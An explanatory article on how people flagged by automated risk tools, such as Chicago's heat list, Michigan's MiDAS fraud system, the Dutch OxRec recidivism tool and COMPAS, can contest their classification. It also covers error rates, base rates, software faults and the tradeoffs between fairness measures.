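# Appeals against automated risk flags: how a person classified as a likely offender can contest the classification

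## What a risk flag is and why the person flagged should be able to answer it

A risk flag is a mark, list entry or risk category that software attaches to a named person to indicate that they are likely to offend or have probably offended already. Police forces keep lists of likely offenders, courts and probation services score people on how likely they are to reoffend, and insurers and benefit agencies score claims for fraud. A flag can lead to a police visit or a stopped payment, but it does not automatically carry the protections of a criminal trial because it is neither a charge nor a conviction. Contesting a flag means arguing that it is wrong or unlawful and should be changed. An appeal is a formal procedure for doing so.

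### From an arrest record to a knock on the door

In July 2013 a Chicago police commander, Barbara West, made an unannounced visit to Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old living on the city's West Side. She told him to commit no more crimes or face the consequences, and warned that he could end up like his best friend, who had been killed the year before. *Chicago police use 'heat list' to prevent violence*, a Chicago Tribune report by Jeremy Gorner from that summer, explains how McDaniel came to her attention.

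McDaniel's police record listed misdemeanour arrests on suspicion of gambling, drug possession and domestic battery, and one misdemeanour conviction. The department's software weighed a person's own record along with who his associates were, what arrests they had, and whether they had been shot. McDaniel probably ranked high because a childhood friend, who had once been arrested with him on a marijuana charge, had died in a shooting.

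A model uses such data to give each person a number, called a risk score. According to Open Casebook, police told McDaniel that he was more likely than 99.9 per cent of Chicagoans to be shot or to have a shooting connected to him. The threshold is the score above which a person is flagged, and here about 420 people were above it. Filter reports that one version of the model recorded 398,684 people, so a department's choice of threshold can greatly change how many people are flagged.

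The immediate consequence for McDaniel was the visit, when police warned him that even a petty offence would now bring the full force of the law. Chicago Police Department's *Gang Violence Reduction Strategy* (2015) later made being on the list one of the criteria district commanders used to pick people for a repeat-offender prosecution programme, along with having been the victim of a shooting. McDaniel had worried from the start that neighbours who saw the police would take him for an informer. According to Techdirt's *How Predictive Policing Got A Chicago Man Shot Twice*, they did, and he was later shot twice.

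The list had some basis. It also included Jacobi Herring, a 21-year-old with only a handful of arrests, who was shot dead within weeks of West's visit to McDaniel. Neither man's story shows how accurate the list was overall. The department dropped the programme in November 2019, and the city's inspector general published a review two months later. The notice announcing that review, *OIG Releases Advisory on the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models*, lists unreliable scores, badly trained officers and a lack of controls among the inspector general's concerns.

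### Terms

McDaniel got more than a warning from the visit. West told him about his friend's death, which amounts to an explanation, meaning an account of why the system produced its result, which may or may not let the person test it. A colleague from a criminal justice college who came with her offered job training, housing help and other social services. That is close to what computer scientists call recourse, in which a person accepts that the first result was correct and changes their own circumstances to get a better one next time. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes recourse, which assumes the decision was valid, from contesting, which starts from the possibility that it was not. McDaniel insisted that he did not belong on the police's radar at all, and job training does not address that claim.

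To answer the flag, McDaniel would have needed meaningful human review, that is, review by a person with the authority, information and time to reach a different result from the software. The reviewer might also have asked whether an equally accurate model would have ranked McDaniel lower. Equally accurate models can give the same person different results, which is called predictive multiplicity.

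Two of the measures of error are easy to confuse because they sound alike but have different denominators. A false positive is a person flagged for something they did not do, or do not go on to do.

| Measure | Among whom | What share it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Everyone in the population | Those who do what the model is trying to predict or detect |
| False positive rate | People who do not offend | Those flagged |
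| False negative rate | People who do offend | Those not flagged |
| Positive predictive value | People flagged | Those for whom the flag is right |

A list can have a low false positive rate even if most of the names on it are mistakes. Chicago has about 2.7 million residents, so if all 420 names on the heat list had been mistakes, the false positive rate would still have been under 0.02 per cent.

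### Three kinds of flag

Police lists are the least specific of the three about what a flag means. EPIC's *AI in Law Enforcement*, a survey by an American privacy organisation, separates software that predicts where crime will happen from software that predicts who will commit it, and only the second kind flags a named person. Both kinds rely mainly on past policing data, so heavy policing of a district feeds into later predictions about the people who live there. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Former Predictive Risk Models* (2020) describes the models as predicting whether someone would become a "party to violence", which covered the victim of a shooting as well as the offender. Someone trying to answer such a flag cannot tell whether the police suspect he will commit violence or are concerned that he will be a victim of it.

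Reoffending scores are used at a more formal stage. Almost every American state uses them in bail, sentencing, prison management or parole decisions. The inputs can include employment, family background and neighbourhood crime, and the output is either a percentage or a category from low to high. COMPAS, one of the most widely used, estimates the likelihood of reoffending within two years. The person scored often has a hearing and sometimes a lawyer, while people on police lists can't count on either. But the score is only one factor in a decision someone else makes. Warren, Ballard and Anderson (2026), in *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice*, found that judges often treat algorithmic recommendations as advice. Such advice is hard to appeal against when nobody records how much it influenced the decision.

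An insurer's fraud score is used to judge whether a claim already made is honest. If a claim scores above the threshold, the insurer sends it to an investigator, or delays or refuses payment. The best-known failure comes from a public scheme, Michigan's unemployment insurance, where a system called MiDAS began flagging claims in October 2013. Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* reports that MiDAS had tagged 40,195 claims as fraudulent by 2015, and that roughly 85 per cent of those tags were false. That is a positive predictive value of about 15 per cent. Michigan imposes heavy financial penalties for unemployment fraud, and the unemployment agency's revenue rose from $3 million to $69 million.

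### Why a prediction is harder to answer than an accusation

The MiDAS tags were suspicions that a person had already done something, whereas McDaniel's flag was about the future. For an appeal, this difference matters more than whether the flag came from police or an insurer, and notation from Freiesleben and colleagues makes it easier to see.

Let *y* be 1 if the person has the property the authority cares about (committed the fraud, will commit the offence) and 0 if not. The authority cannot observe *y*, so it collects recorded facts *x*, estimates the probability *p(x)* that *y* is 1, and flags the person if *p(x)* exceeds a threshold *τ*. The flag can be wrong because *y* is 0, as when a flagged claimant was honest. It can also be wrong because correct data and a sound model would have given a probability below *τ*.

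When a flag concerns the past, *y* already has a value by the time of the appeal, and evidence about it may exist. A claimant accused of hiding wages, for example, can produce payslips. When a flag concerns the future, *y* has no value yet. Neither McDaniel nor the police could show in July 2013 whether he would be involved in a shooting in 2015, so whoever carries the burden of proof on that question loses. Freiesleben and colleagues use loan default and exam cheating as their running examples and apply one definition to both. This rather hides the problem, because the student accused of cheating is arguing about a past event and the loan applicant about a possible future one.

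Waiting to see what happens does not help much either. If a person is given a 20 per cent chance of reoffending, neither staying out of trouble nor reoffending refutes the estimate. The flag may also change the outcome, because a warning may deter someone or a police visit may expose him to danger. McDaniel became the victim of a shooting, so the prediction came true by the department's definition, but on Techdirt's account the visits helped cause the shooting.

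A person flagged for what they might do in the future can still argue that a recorded fact is wrong, that the authority left out a fact that would change the result, or that equally good models disagree about them. These are real grounds for appeal, but they are technical and depend on information that the authority holds.

### The case for a right to contest

Much of the legal argument is based on American due process, the constitutional rule that government must give people notice and a hearing before it takes away their liberty or property. Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) applied that rule to automated decisions by public agencies, from benefit terminations to the "No Fly" list of suspected terrorists. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argued for a general right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, that could also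 apply to private companies.

The simplest reason for such a right is that the person flagged has information the system lacks. When a Tribune reporter went to addresses on the Chicago list, a number of the people no longer lived there or were locked up. One was serving two consecutive four-year sentences. Any relative at the address could have told the police this. Notice and a hearing exist partly to catch such errors, and Citron adds that the notice must disclose the evidence, since people cannot correct a record they have not seen.

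Another argument, which holds even where the data are perfect, is that people should be judged on what they have done and not on their resemblance to others. EPIC gives the example of a man convicted of public drunkenness who may score as high risk because he is homeless, while a child molester may score as low risk because he has a job. In an earlier article, *Binary Governance* (2019), Kaminski separated this kind of objection, which concerns dignity and the legitimacy of the reasons given, from the concern to prevent error and bias. Taken to its conclusion, the argument would rule out risk assessment altogether and not merely require an appeal from it, because every statistical prediction relies on resemblance, as does a probation officer's hunch. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that, before an authority acts on a resemblance, the person should be able to present their own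 conduct to somebody who can take it into account.

Appeals also help the authority correct mistakes it might otherwise overlook. Citron observes that agencies have good reason to look for people the system missed, but little reason to look for people it wrongly flagged. Officials will study the matching software if a terrorist gets onto a plane, but probably not if it matches a four-year-old to a terrorist. A system corrected only for missed people drifts towards flagging more people, and appeals counter that drift by bringing wrongful flags to light. They rarely reveal the opposite mistake, because a defendant whose file omits a prison term in another state gets a score that is too low and has no reason to complain. But the authority already has a motive to find that kind of mistake.

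Citron also addresses cost. American courts decide how much process a person is due by weighing the interest at stake and the likely gain in accuracy against the expense. Suppose that expert evidence about a program costs *C* and exposes a fault that would otherwise have harmed *n* later people at a cost of *b* each. A court looking only at the single case compares *C* with *b* and refuses the expert. Citron argues that the court should compare *C* with *n* × *b*, discounting future benefits, because once programmers have fixed the code, every later case benefits at almost no extra cost. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems*, likewise value challenges as a way to discover systemic errors. The argument is strong for faults that affect many people, such as a rule that confuses similar names. For one wrongly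 recorded arrest, *n* is close to 1, and the argument for letting the person answer has to rest on the other reasons.

### The case against, and the reply

The legal scholar Aziz Huq rejects each of the usual justifications for a right to a human decision. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) supports his alternative, a right to better decisions whether humans or machines make them. The Psyche essay makes a short, serious case for this view. Adding human review to a statistical tool tends to produce more mistakes, a finding that goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954. People with money and confidence appeal more readily than people without, even when the tool was right about them. If reviewers give in to them, total error rises and the remaining mistakes fall on the poor. Complaints are also a skewed sample of errors. Huq would therefore require audits of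 the whole system, or an ombudsman, and give people a right to a well-calibrated instrument, one whose estimated risks match what happens.

The evidence on accuracy is less damaging to appeals than it looks. Meehl compared expert judgement with statistical formulas, but an appellant may bring facts that the formula never had. The essay's own Michigan figures also suggest that human review can help. Staff working with MiDAS made false fraud findings at a rate of about 44 per cent, which the essay calls little better than a coin toss, but this is roughly half the rate of the software alone. The two groups of claims may have differed, so the figures do not prove that human review helped, though they certainly do not prove that it hurt. The objection about who appeals is harder to answer, and it applies directly to any procedure that requires a lawyer.

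Appeals also take staff time, especially when an expert has to analyze a program in detail. A single audit can uncover a fault that would otherwise take hundreds of hearings to correct. Disclosure is also risky, because an insurer that tells claimants what raises a fraud score also tells fraudsters what to avoid. Citron accepts that national security may outweigh advance notice for the "No Fly" list, but she wants courts to insist on notice in nearly all other settings. Disclosure helps offenders more when they can change the input, as a false claimant can by rewording a claim form, than when the input is a past event such as a friend's murder.

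American proposals had concentrated on system-wide measures such as audits, and Kaminski and Urban argue for an individual right of appeal "in addition". Suppose a tool flags 1,000 people and is right about 800. An audit can establish that 200 flags are wrong, which appeals cannot do because only some people appeal. But the audit does not identify those 200 people, and the auditors may well judge the tool accurate enough and leave them all flagged. *Binary Governance* similarly argues that audits are suited to correcting error and bias, while concerns about dignity and justification call for individual rights.

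This reply does not settle the worry that reviewers will make things worse. Whether they do depends on who they are and what information they have, and "a right to contest" can mean very different procedures. Kaminski and Urban classify these procedures on two scales, one from fixed rules to open standards and the other from purely procedural guarantees to substantive rights. One of their working examples is the American scheme for disputing credit card charges. Frank Pasquale takes a harder position in *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021), arguing that vulnerable people should not be induced to trade away basic rights, even if they are projected to be better off.

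Few writers who favour either individual challenges or system-wide checks want only one of the two. Citron's proposals rely heavily on system-wide measures such as software testing and public review boards. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) asked for regulators to test scoring systems and for individuals to have a meaningful chance to challenge scores that miscategorise them. Warren and colleagues, writing for an American task force on AI in criminal justice, advise agencies not to expand their use of prediction tools until they have reliable auditing, human oversight and a route to redress.

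## Estimating how many flagged people are flagged wrongly

An agency needs a rough idea of what share of its flags are wrong before it can design an appeal procedure. A small office can probably handle the appeals if one flag in twenty is wrong, but if nineteen in twenty are wrong, the agency should ask whether to act on the flags at all. A developer's accuracy figures are not enough to estimate this share, because it also depends on how common the offence is among the people scored.

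### The arithmetic

The calculation needs three numbers. One is the base rate, *p*. Sensitivity, *s*, is the share of people who offend whom the tool flags, or one minus the false negative rate. Specificity, *c*, is the share of people who do not offend whom the tool leaves unflagged, or one minus the false positive rate. The positive predictive value is then

PPV = *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*))

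The numerator is the share of the population that the tool flags correctly, and the denominator is the share that it flags at all.

Suppose that 1 per cent of 100,000 people will commit a serious violent offence, and that a tool has a sensitivity of 70 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent. The tool flags 700 of the 1,000 people who will offend. It also flags a tenth of the other 99,000, which is 9,900 people. That makes 10,600 flags, of which 700, or 6.6 per cent, are correct. The same tool gives very different results in populations where offending is more common:

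| Base rate | People who will offend | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 700 | 9,900 | 6.6% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 7,000 | 9,000 | 43.8% |
| 40% | 40,000 | 28,000 | 6,000 | 82.4% |

A police force that screens a whole city for future killers faces a base rate at or below the one in the top row. A probation service that scores convicted people for any kind of reoffending faces one much nearer the bottom row. *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* (Beaudry, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports that 43 per cent of 1,770 people reoffended within two years of release. A police force can therefore learn very little from a tool's good record in probation about how it would do on the general public. At a base rate of 1 per cent, the tool in the example would need a specificity of about 99.3 per cent for even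 half its flags to be right.

The calculation is quicker with odds. A flag multiplies the odds that a person will offend by *s* / (1 − *c*), which is 7 in the example. Odds of 1 to 99 become 7 to 99, and odds of 2 to 3 become 14 to 3. An auditor can use this ratio to compare tools without knowing the base rate. Real tools tend to have lower ratios than the example.

### A reoffending tool in use

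OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool, estimates the chance that someone will reoffend within one or two years. It uses 13 facts about the person, including age, sex, past violence, work, income and drug use. Oxford researchers built it from the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners. The Dutch probation service adopted it in 2018 and used it about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024.

Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation*, tested the tool on 9,072 people released from Dutch prisons and 6,329 on probation. A smaller share of them reoffended than in Sweden, so the researchers first had to adjust the formulas to predict lower risks. The results below cover the two years after assessment. The cut-off is the predicted risk at which a person enters the medium or the high category.

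| Group and outcome | Cut-off | Base rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released prisoners, violence | 10% (medium) | 16% | 91% | 32% | 20% |
| Released prisoners, violence | 30% (high) | 16% | 12% | 94% | 27% |
| Released prisoners, any offence | 30% (medium) | 44% | 90% | 31% | 51% |
| Released prisoners, any offence | 50% (high) | 44% | 50% | 74% | 60% |
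| People on probation, violence | 10% (medium) | 11% | 71% | 59% | 17% |
| People on probation, any offence | 30% (medium) | 28% | 54% | 69% | 40% |

Of every 100 released prisoners whom the tool rated at high risk of violence, 73 had no violent offence on record two years later. Of all the released prisoners who did have one, 88 per cent had not been rated high risk. Lowering the cut-off to 10 per cent flags nearly everyone who goes on to have a violent offence recorded, but also 68 per cent of those who do not. At these cut-offs, a flag no more than roughly doubles the odds of a recorded violent offence.

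OxRec is not unusually poor. Fazel and colleagues cite a pooled false positive rate of 64 per cent for other violence tools, and field studies in which some widely used instruments did worse at ranking people by risk. The usual measure of ranking is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. OxRec's AUC was between 0.67 and 0.69 for all four combinations of group and outcome in the table, while its positive predictive value ranged from 17 to 60 per cent. An agency that publishes only the AUC therefore tells a flagged person almost nothing about the chance that the flag is wrong.

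A person labelled "high risk" who does not offend has not necessarily been classified wrongly. The category begins at a predicted risk of 30 per cent, so most people in it should turn out not to be violent even if the tool works perfectly. The appropriate test of a probability is its calibration, or how closely it matches the rate at which the event happens. Everyone in the high category for violence had a predicted risk of at least 30 per cent, and 27 per cent offended. The estimates for that group may have been slightly too high, though the margin of error runs from 23 to 32 per cent. But judges and probation officers also see the word "high", and those who take it to mean that a person will probably offend will be wrong about most of the people in the category.

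### Faults in the Dutch software

All these figures describe the formulas that the researchers tested, which differed from the software the Dutch probation service was running. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, which the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) published in February 2026 after a ten-month investigation, identified three faults in that software, all dating from its introduction in 2018.

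The most serious was that programmers had swapped the formulas for detained and non-detained people. The published formula for any reoffending within two years has the form

risk = 1 − *S*^exp(*k*(*B* − 0.039))

Here *B* is the sum of the weights for the person's answers, and *S* is the share of people at the baseline who do not reoffend. The scaling factor *k* comes from the Dutch adjustment, and the 0.039 replaces a question about immigrant status that the Dutch version leaves out. For released prisoners, *S* is 0.4450 and *k* is 0.8604. For others, *S* is 0.5612 and *k* is 0.7741. If a person's weights sum to zero, the prisoner formula gives a risk of 54 per cent and the other formula gives 43 per cent. With the formulas swapped, a prisoner with that score dropped from high risk to medium, and someone who had never been in detention rose from medium to high.

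Another fault, with a much smaller effect, was a weight of 0.512 for drug problems instead of 0.571. For a prisoner with a drug problem and no other weights, this error lowers the estimate from about 72 to 70 per cent.

The software also treated people detained for less than six months as if they had not been detained. Because of the swap, it then applied the correct formula to them by accident. In the Dutch test, 76 per cent of released prisoners had served less than six months, so the two faults may have cancelled out for most prisoners. Repairing only the swap would have given these people the wrong formula. Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the government's letter to parliament, reports that the probation service repaired the swap in autumn 2025. The service paused OxRec on 12 February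 2026 and will check all the software before using it again.

To measure the combined effect of the faults, the inspectors generated every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million, and calculated each result with and without the faults. For general reoffending, the faults put 14.4 per cent of combinations in too low a category and 6.7 per cent in too high a one, about 21 per cent in all. For violent reoffending, the shares were 4.2 and 1.7 per cent, about 6 per cent in all. The average underestimate of general risk was 4.9 percentage points, and the average overestimate was 6.2.

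The simulation behind these percentages counts every combination of answers once, however rare it is among real people. For instance, three of the four possible answers on length of detention are six months or more, but only about a fifth of the released prisoners in the Dutch test had served that long. Multiplying 43,500 assessments by 21 per cent would therefore not give the number of people affected, which could be higher or lower. The percentages have been easy to misread because DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reported that the system "gets it wrong 20% of the time", and the inspectors themselves write of 21 per cent of "cases".

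Seena Fazel, one of the tool's developers, said in a statement to NL Times (*Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending*, 2026) that the flawed predictions came from errors in local software that the original developers had no part in. Fazel also disputes the size of the problem, having run a simulation of 100,000 people that found an average difference in predicted risk of about 1 per cent. That is close to what the inspectors found for violent reoffending but well below their figures for general reoffending. An average can also look small because errors in opposite directions cancel out, and the statement does not give the share of people whose category changed.

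Fazel is right about the swap and the drug weight, but the inspectors' simulation also counted the effect of leaving out two questions from the Swedish original, on immigrant status and severe mental illness. Fazel and colleagues had themselves published Dutch formulas for violent reoffending without those questions, so not all of the difference comes from local programming. Fazel thinks leaving out severe mental illness matters little, because no more than 3 per cent of comparable people have such a condition. However, the tool calculates the risk for those people as if they did not have it.

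Nobody knows how many people got a different sentence or release date because of the faults. DutchNews.nl reports that the probation director told the current affairs programme Nieuwsuur this was very unlikely to have happened. The government's March 2026 answers to parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris*, 2026) say that nobody can establish whether the faults changed any advice, because a probation officer's judgement cannot be reconstructed afterwards. If so, the director's estimate is not based on a count.

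The inspectors found the correct category for violence in 94 per cent of combinations, but "correct" here means only the category that the intended formula would have given. That formula was itself wrong about most of the people it placed in the high category. A flagged person may therefore need to ask both whether the software followed the formula and how often the formula is right.

### Arrests in place of offences

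Even a faultless program needs a record of who offended, and no agency has a complete one. Fazel and colleagues took their outcomes from official criminal registers, which is standard practice. Some of the 73 "wrong" flags in every 100 may belong to people who were violent and never caught. Police records may also include people who did nothing, since an arrest requires only suspicion. An agency that counts arrests will usually find a higher base rate of reoffending than one that counts convictions, which raises every positive predictive value.

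If the police missed the same share of everyone's offences, an evaluator could correct for it. In the earlier example of 100,000 people, the tool flags 10,600, including 700 of the 1,000 real offenders. Suppose the police arrest 30 per cent of offenders, whether flagged or not, and never arrest an innocent person. An evaluator who relies on arrests would count 210 correct flags and report a positive predictive value of 2 per cent, when the true figure is 6.6 per cent. The evaluator's figure for sensitivity would still be correct, at 70 per cent.

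Now suppose the police closely watch the people flagged and arrest 60 per cent of the offenders among them. The evaluator counts 420 correct flags, so the positive predictive value appears to have doubled to 4 per cent. The police arrest only 90 of the 300 offenders the tool missed, so sensitivity appears to be 420 out of 510, or 82 per cent. The tool has not improved, and it would look even better if the extra attention also led the police to arrest innocent people.

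Retraining the model on these arrests builds the effect into the next version. An arrest can therefore count as evidence that a flag was correct only if the police would have made the arrest without the flag, and an agency that acts on every flag cannot tell whether they would have.

### Chicago's list

The Strategic Subject List, the heat list on which Robert McDaniel appeared, is an example of this. In *Predictions put into practice*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated the 2013 pilot by comparing the 426 people on the list with similar people who were not on it, and by examining the city's homicide trend. People on the list were no more or less likely than the comparison group to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The pilot had no detectable effect on the city's homicides.

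Saunders and colleagues suggest that those arrests happened because some officers used the list to find suspects for unsolved shootings. Someone checking the list against arrest records alone might have counted them as successful predictions. The study cannot show how often officers used the list this way, and matching may have missed real differences between the groups. The study was designed to measure how being on the list affected people, so it does not provide a positive predictive value. Being shot is a better outcome for testing such a list than being arrested for a shooting, because it depends less on whom the police choose to investigate.

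The inputs had the same weakness. According to KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims*, the score drew on a person's age at their latest arrest, their arrests for unlawful weapons, and how often they had been the victim of a shooting, battery or assault. So a stop prompted by the list could lead to a weapons arrest that raised the person's score.

Early versions also used gang affiliation, which the developers later dropped. A press analysis reposted by the AI Incident Database suggests why it was of little use. Nearly 65,000 Chicagoans had a gang affiliation, while about 2,250 people on the list were involved in a shooting. Even if all 2,250 had been gang members, flagging every gang member would have been right about 3.5 per cent of the time. If the 2,250 were among the 398,684 people in the version of the model that Filter describes, the base rate was under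 0.6 per cent. At that rate, fewer than 4 in 100 flags would be right, even with a tool as good as the one in the first example.

The same analysis describes how testing a list after the event can overstate its accuracy. The department kept updating the scores, so someone with a score of 460 who was shot in April 2016 would probably have had a score about 20 points higher by July. The July scores would therefore partly reflect the April shootings they were being tested against. The analysts thought the effect was small in this case. An auditor can avoid it by using only scores saved before the period being tested.

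By the time the programme ended, the department had spent ten years and $3.8 million in federal grants on the list and its successor, which sorted people into risk tiers. The Chicago Office of Inspector General was concerned about the unreliable scores, and also that the models may have attached negative consequences to arrests that never led to a conviction. A person cleared after an arrest could still have a higher score because of it.

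### Air passengers in the European Union

Passenger screening provides a different way to count errors. Under a 2016 European Union directive, airlines send booking data to a national police unit, which automatically compares it with databases and with preset criteria for terrorism and serious crime. An officer must review each match before the unit passes it on. The rejected matches give a running count of flags the agency itself considers wrong.

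The Court of Justice of the European Union's 2022 judgment *Ligue des droits humains* cites European Commission figures for 2018 and 2019, the scheme's first years. Officers rejected at least five out of six of the people whom the automated comparison had identified, so its positive predictive value was at most about 17 per cent, close to the figure for Michigan's fraud software.

The count is useful because it does not require waiting for an arrest, but it measures only how often officers agree with the software. The remaining sixth are people whom an officer thought worth a closer look, and many of them may have done nothing. Officers may also have rejected some matches wrongly, and nobody reviews the passengers the system did not flag, so its sensitivity is unknown. Nor does a single rejection rate separate mistaken matches with someone else's name in a database from flags caused by a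 poor criterion.

A low rejection rate could mean either that the matches were good or that officers were approving whatever the computer produced. To tell the difference, an agency could have a second officer review a sample of the same files without seeing the automated result.

### What to publish before acting on a flag

The Dutch government's public entry for the probation tool, Algorithm Register's *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, gives the cut-offs for each category and a link to the Dutch test. It does not state a single error rate. A suspect who reads it learns that 50 per cent or more counts as a high risk of reoffending, but not how often people in that category go on to reoffend. An agency should publish at least the following:

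- The event that the flag predicts or alleges, the period it covers, and whether the agency counts arrests, charges or convictions as proof of it.
- The base rate among the people the agency actually scores, with the year and the source.
- The cut-off, and the number of people above it each year.
- Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value at that cut-off, with margins of error, from a test on people whose records the developers did not use to build the model.
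- Predicted and observed rates side by side for each risk category.
- The date on which someone last checked the live software against the published formula, and the share of real cases that changed category in each direction.
- The share of flags that reviewers reject, where staff review them before anyone acts.

The list should also include separate error rates for different groups, which need their own check. Most of the other figures take little work to produce. The Dutch service already had a published test that included nearly all the error rates, and a hand calculation of the score for one person who had never been detained would probably have exposed the swapped formulas in 2018.

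The hardest figure to obtain is a positive predictive value that police action has not distorted. The cleanest way to get one is to run the tool without telling anyone the results, wait until the prediction period is over, and then compare the saved flags with what happened. For a two-year prediction, the agency would have to wait two years before using flags that might have helped it prevent harm. An agency that cannot accept the delay could withhold only a random sample of flags from its officers and follow those people in the same way. If it will not do that either, it should publish the arrest-based figure with a warning that its officers' actions may have distorted it.

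## Checking whether wrong flags fall more heavily on some groups

A tool with a tolerable overall error rate can still make far more mistakes about one group than about another. To check for this, an auditor chooses which groups to compare and which kind of error to count, calculates the figures, and then looks for the cause of any difference. The choice of error needs the most care because two sensible measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same tool, as happened in 2016 with COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending.

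### Choosing the groups

An audit can find gaps only between the groups it compares. The obvious groups to compare are those that discrimination law protects, such as racial groups and the two sexes. Combinations of these are also obvious choices, since a tool may treat Black women differently from both Black men and white women. The best-known COMPAS audit, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, concentrated on Black and white defendants. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) later used the same data to compare Hispanic defendants with everyone else, on the reasoning that tools developed mainly on white people may work less well for minorities.

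Flags can also be wrong more often for one sex than the other. Among people COMPAS rated high risk, ProPublica estimated that 61.2 per cent of the men reoffended within two years but only 47.5 per cent of the women. The company that made COMPAS sold a separate test for women, but the Florida county in the study did not use it. A judge there who read "high risk" the same way for everyone would have overestimated how likely women were to reoffend.

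Some groups are too small to yield reliable error rates. A recent study of people leaving American federal prisons included 96 Asian women, only one of whom was later arrested for violence, so an error rate for those arrested would rest on a single case. An auditor can sometimes solve this by pooling several years of data, if the tool has not changed in that time.

### Choosing the error: the COMPAS dispute

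ProPublica, an American news organisation, used a public records request to get the COMPAS scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Its reporters limited their analysis to the 7,214 people who had been scored before trial and had at least two years of later records, and matched them to new arrests by name and date of birth. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters counted a score of 5 or above, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as a flag.

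| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the two middle rows that the tool was biased. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been flagged, while white defendants who did reoffend were more likely than black ones not to have been flagged. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, pointed to the bottom row. A flag was right about six times in ten for both groups, so a judge could give it the same weight for either. The company said the test therefore served its customers, mainly judges, well. ProPublica replied that the test looked very different to defendants, particularly those wrongly classified as future criminals.

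ProPublica and Northpointe both calculated correctly, but they measured different things. ProPublica measured how many of the people who did not reoffend had been flagged by the tool, while Northpointe measured how many of the people flagged went on to reoffend. A defendant has good reason to care about the first figure, and a judge needs the second to decide how far to trust a score.

Some critics thought ProPublica had set the cut-off too low. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova (2017) tried higher cut-offs and found that a large gap in wrong flags remained between Black and white defendants. Longer criminal records did not fully explain the gap either. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a flag were about 2.6 times as high for Black people as for white people. Adjusting for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of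 the charge reduced this ratio to 1.72.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's reporters had applied a cut-off date incorrectly, which left too many reoffenders in the sample. Correcting this lowered the base rate of reoffending for all defendants from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent. The false positive and false negative rates, which ProPublica relied on, barely changed, because each is calculated within one outcome group, and extra reoffenders do not alter the share of non-reoffenders flagged. The positive predictive value, which Northpointe relied on, falls from the 61 per cent ProPublica reported to about 52 per cent when calculated from the corrected base rate and ProPublica's overall error rates.

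### Why a tool cannot usually pass both tests

Chouldechova showed that the two findings were linked. The false positive rate (FPR), the false negative rate (FNR), the positive predictive value (PPV) and the base rate *p* always satisfy

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

This follows from counting people. The tool correctly flags a share *p*(1 − FNR) of the population. Multiplying that share by (1 − PPV)/PPV, the number of wrong flags for every correct one, gives the share it flags wrongly. Dividing the result by 1 − *p*, the share who do not offend, gives the false positive rate.

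If a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in two groups of 1,000 people, 60 per cent of its flags are correct and it misses 35 per cent of offenders in each group. In the first group the base rate is 50 per cent, so the tool flags 325 of the 500 offenders. Since 60 per cent of flags are correct, it must also flag about 217 of the 500 people who do not offend, a false positive rate of 43 per cent. In the second group the base rate is 30 per cent, so the tool flags 195 of the 300 offenders and 130 of the 700 others, a false positive rate of 19 per cent. Flagged people are equally likely to offend in both groups, but an innocent member of the first is more than twice as likely to be flagged.

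When base rates differ between groups, an agency has to accept a difference in the PPV, the false positive rate or the false negative rate. It could equalise the PPV and the false positive rate, but for COMPAS that would have meant missing about 70 per cent of the Black defendants who reoffended. Chouldechova thought it might sometimes be better to let the PPVs differ, for instance by using a different cut-off for each group. That closes the gap in false positive rates, but two people with the same score are then treated differently because of their race, which many legal systems would forbid.

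Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result, which covers risk scores as well as yes-or-no flags. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who get a score of 30 per cent, 30 per cent offend, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not offend have the same average score in both groups.
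- Balance for the positive class: people who do offend have the same average score in both groups.

A method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Even meeting them approximately requires data that come close to one of those two cases. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so an agency that scrapped its software and went back to a panel of probation officers would still face the same choice.

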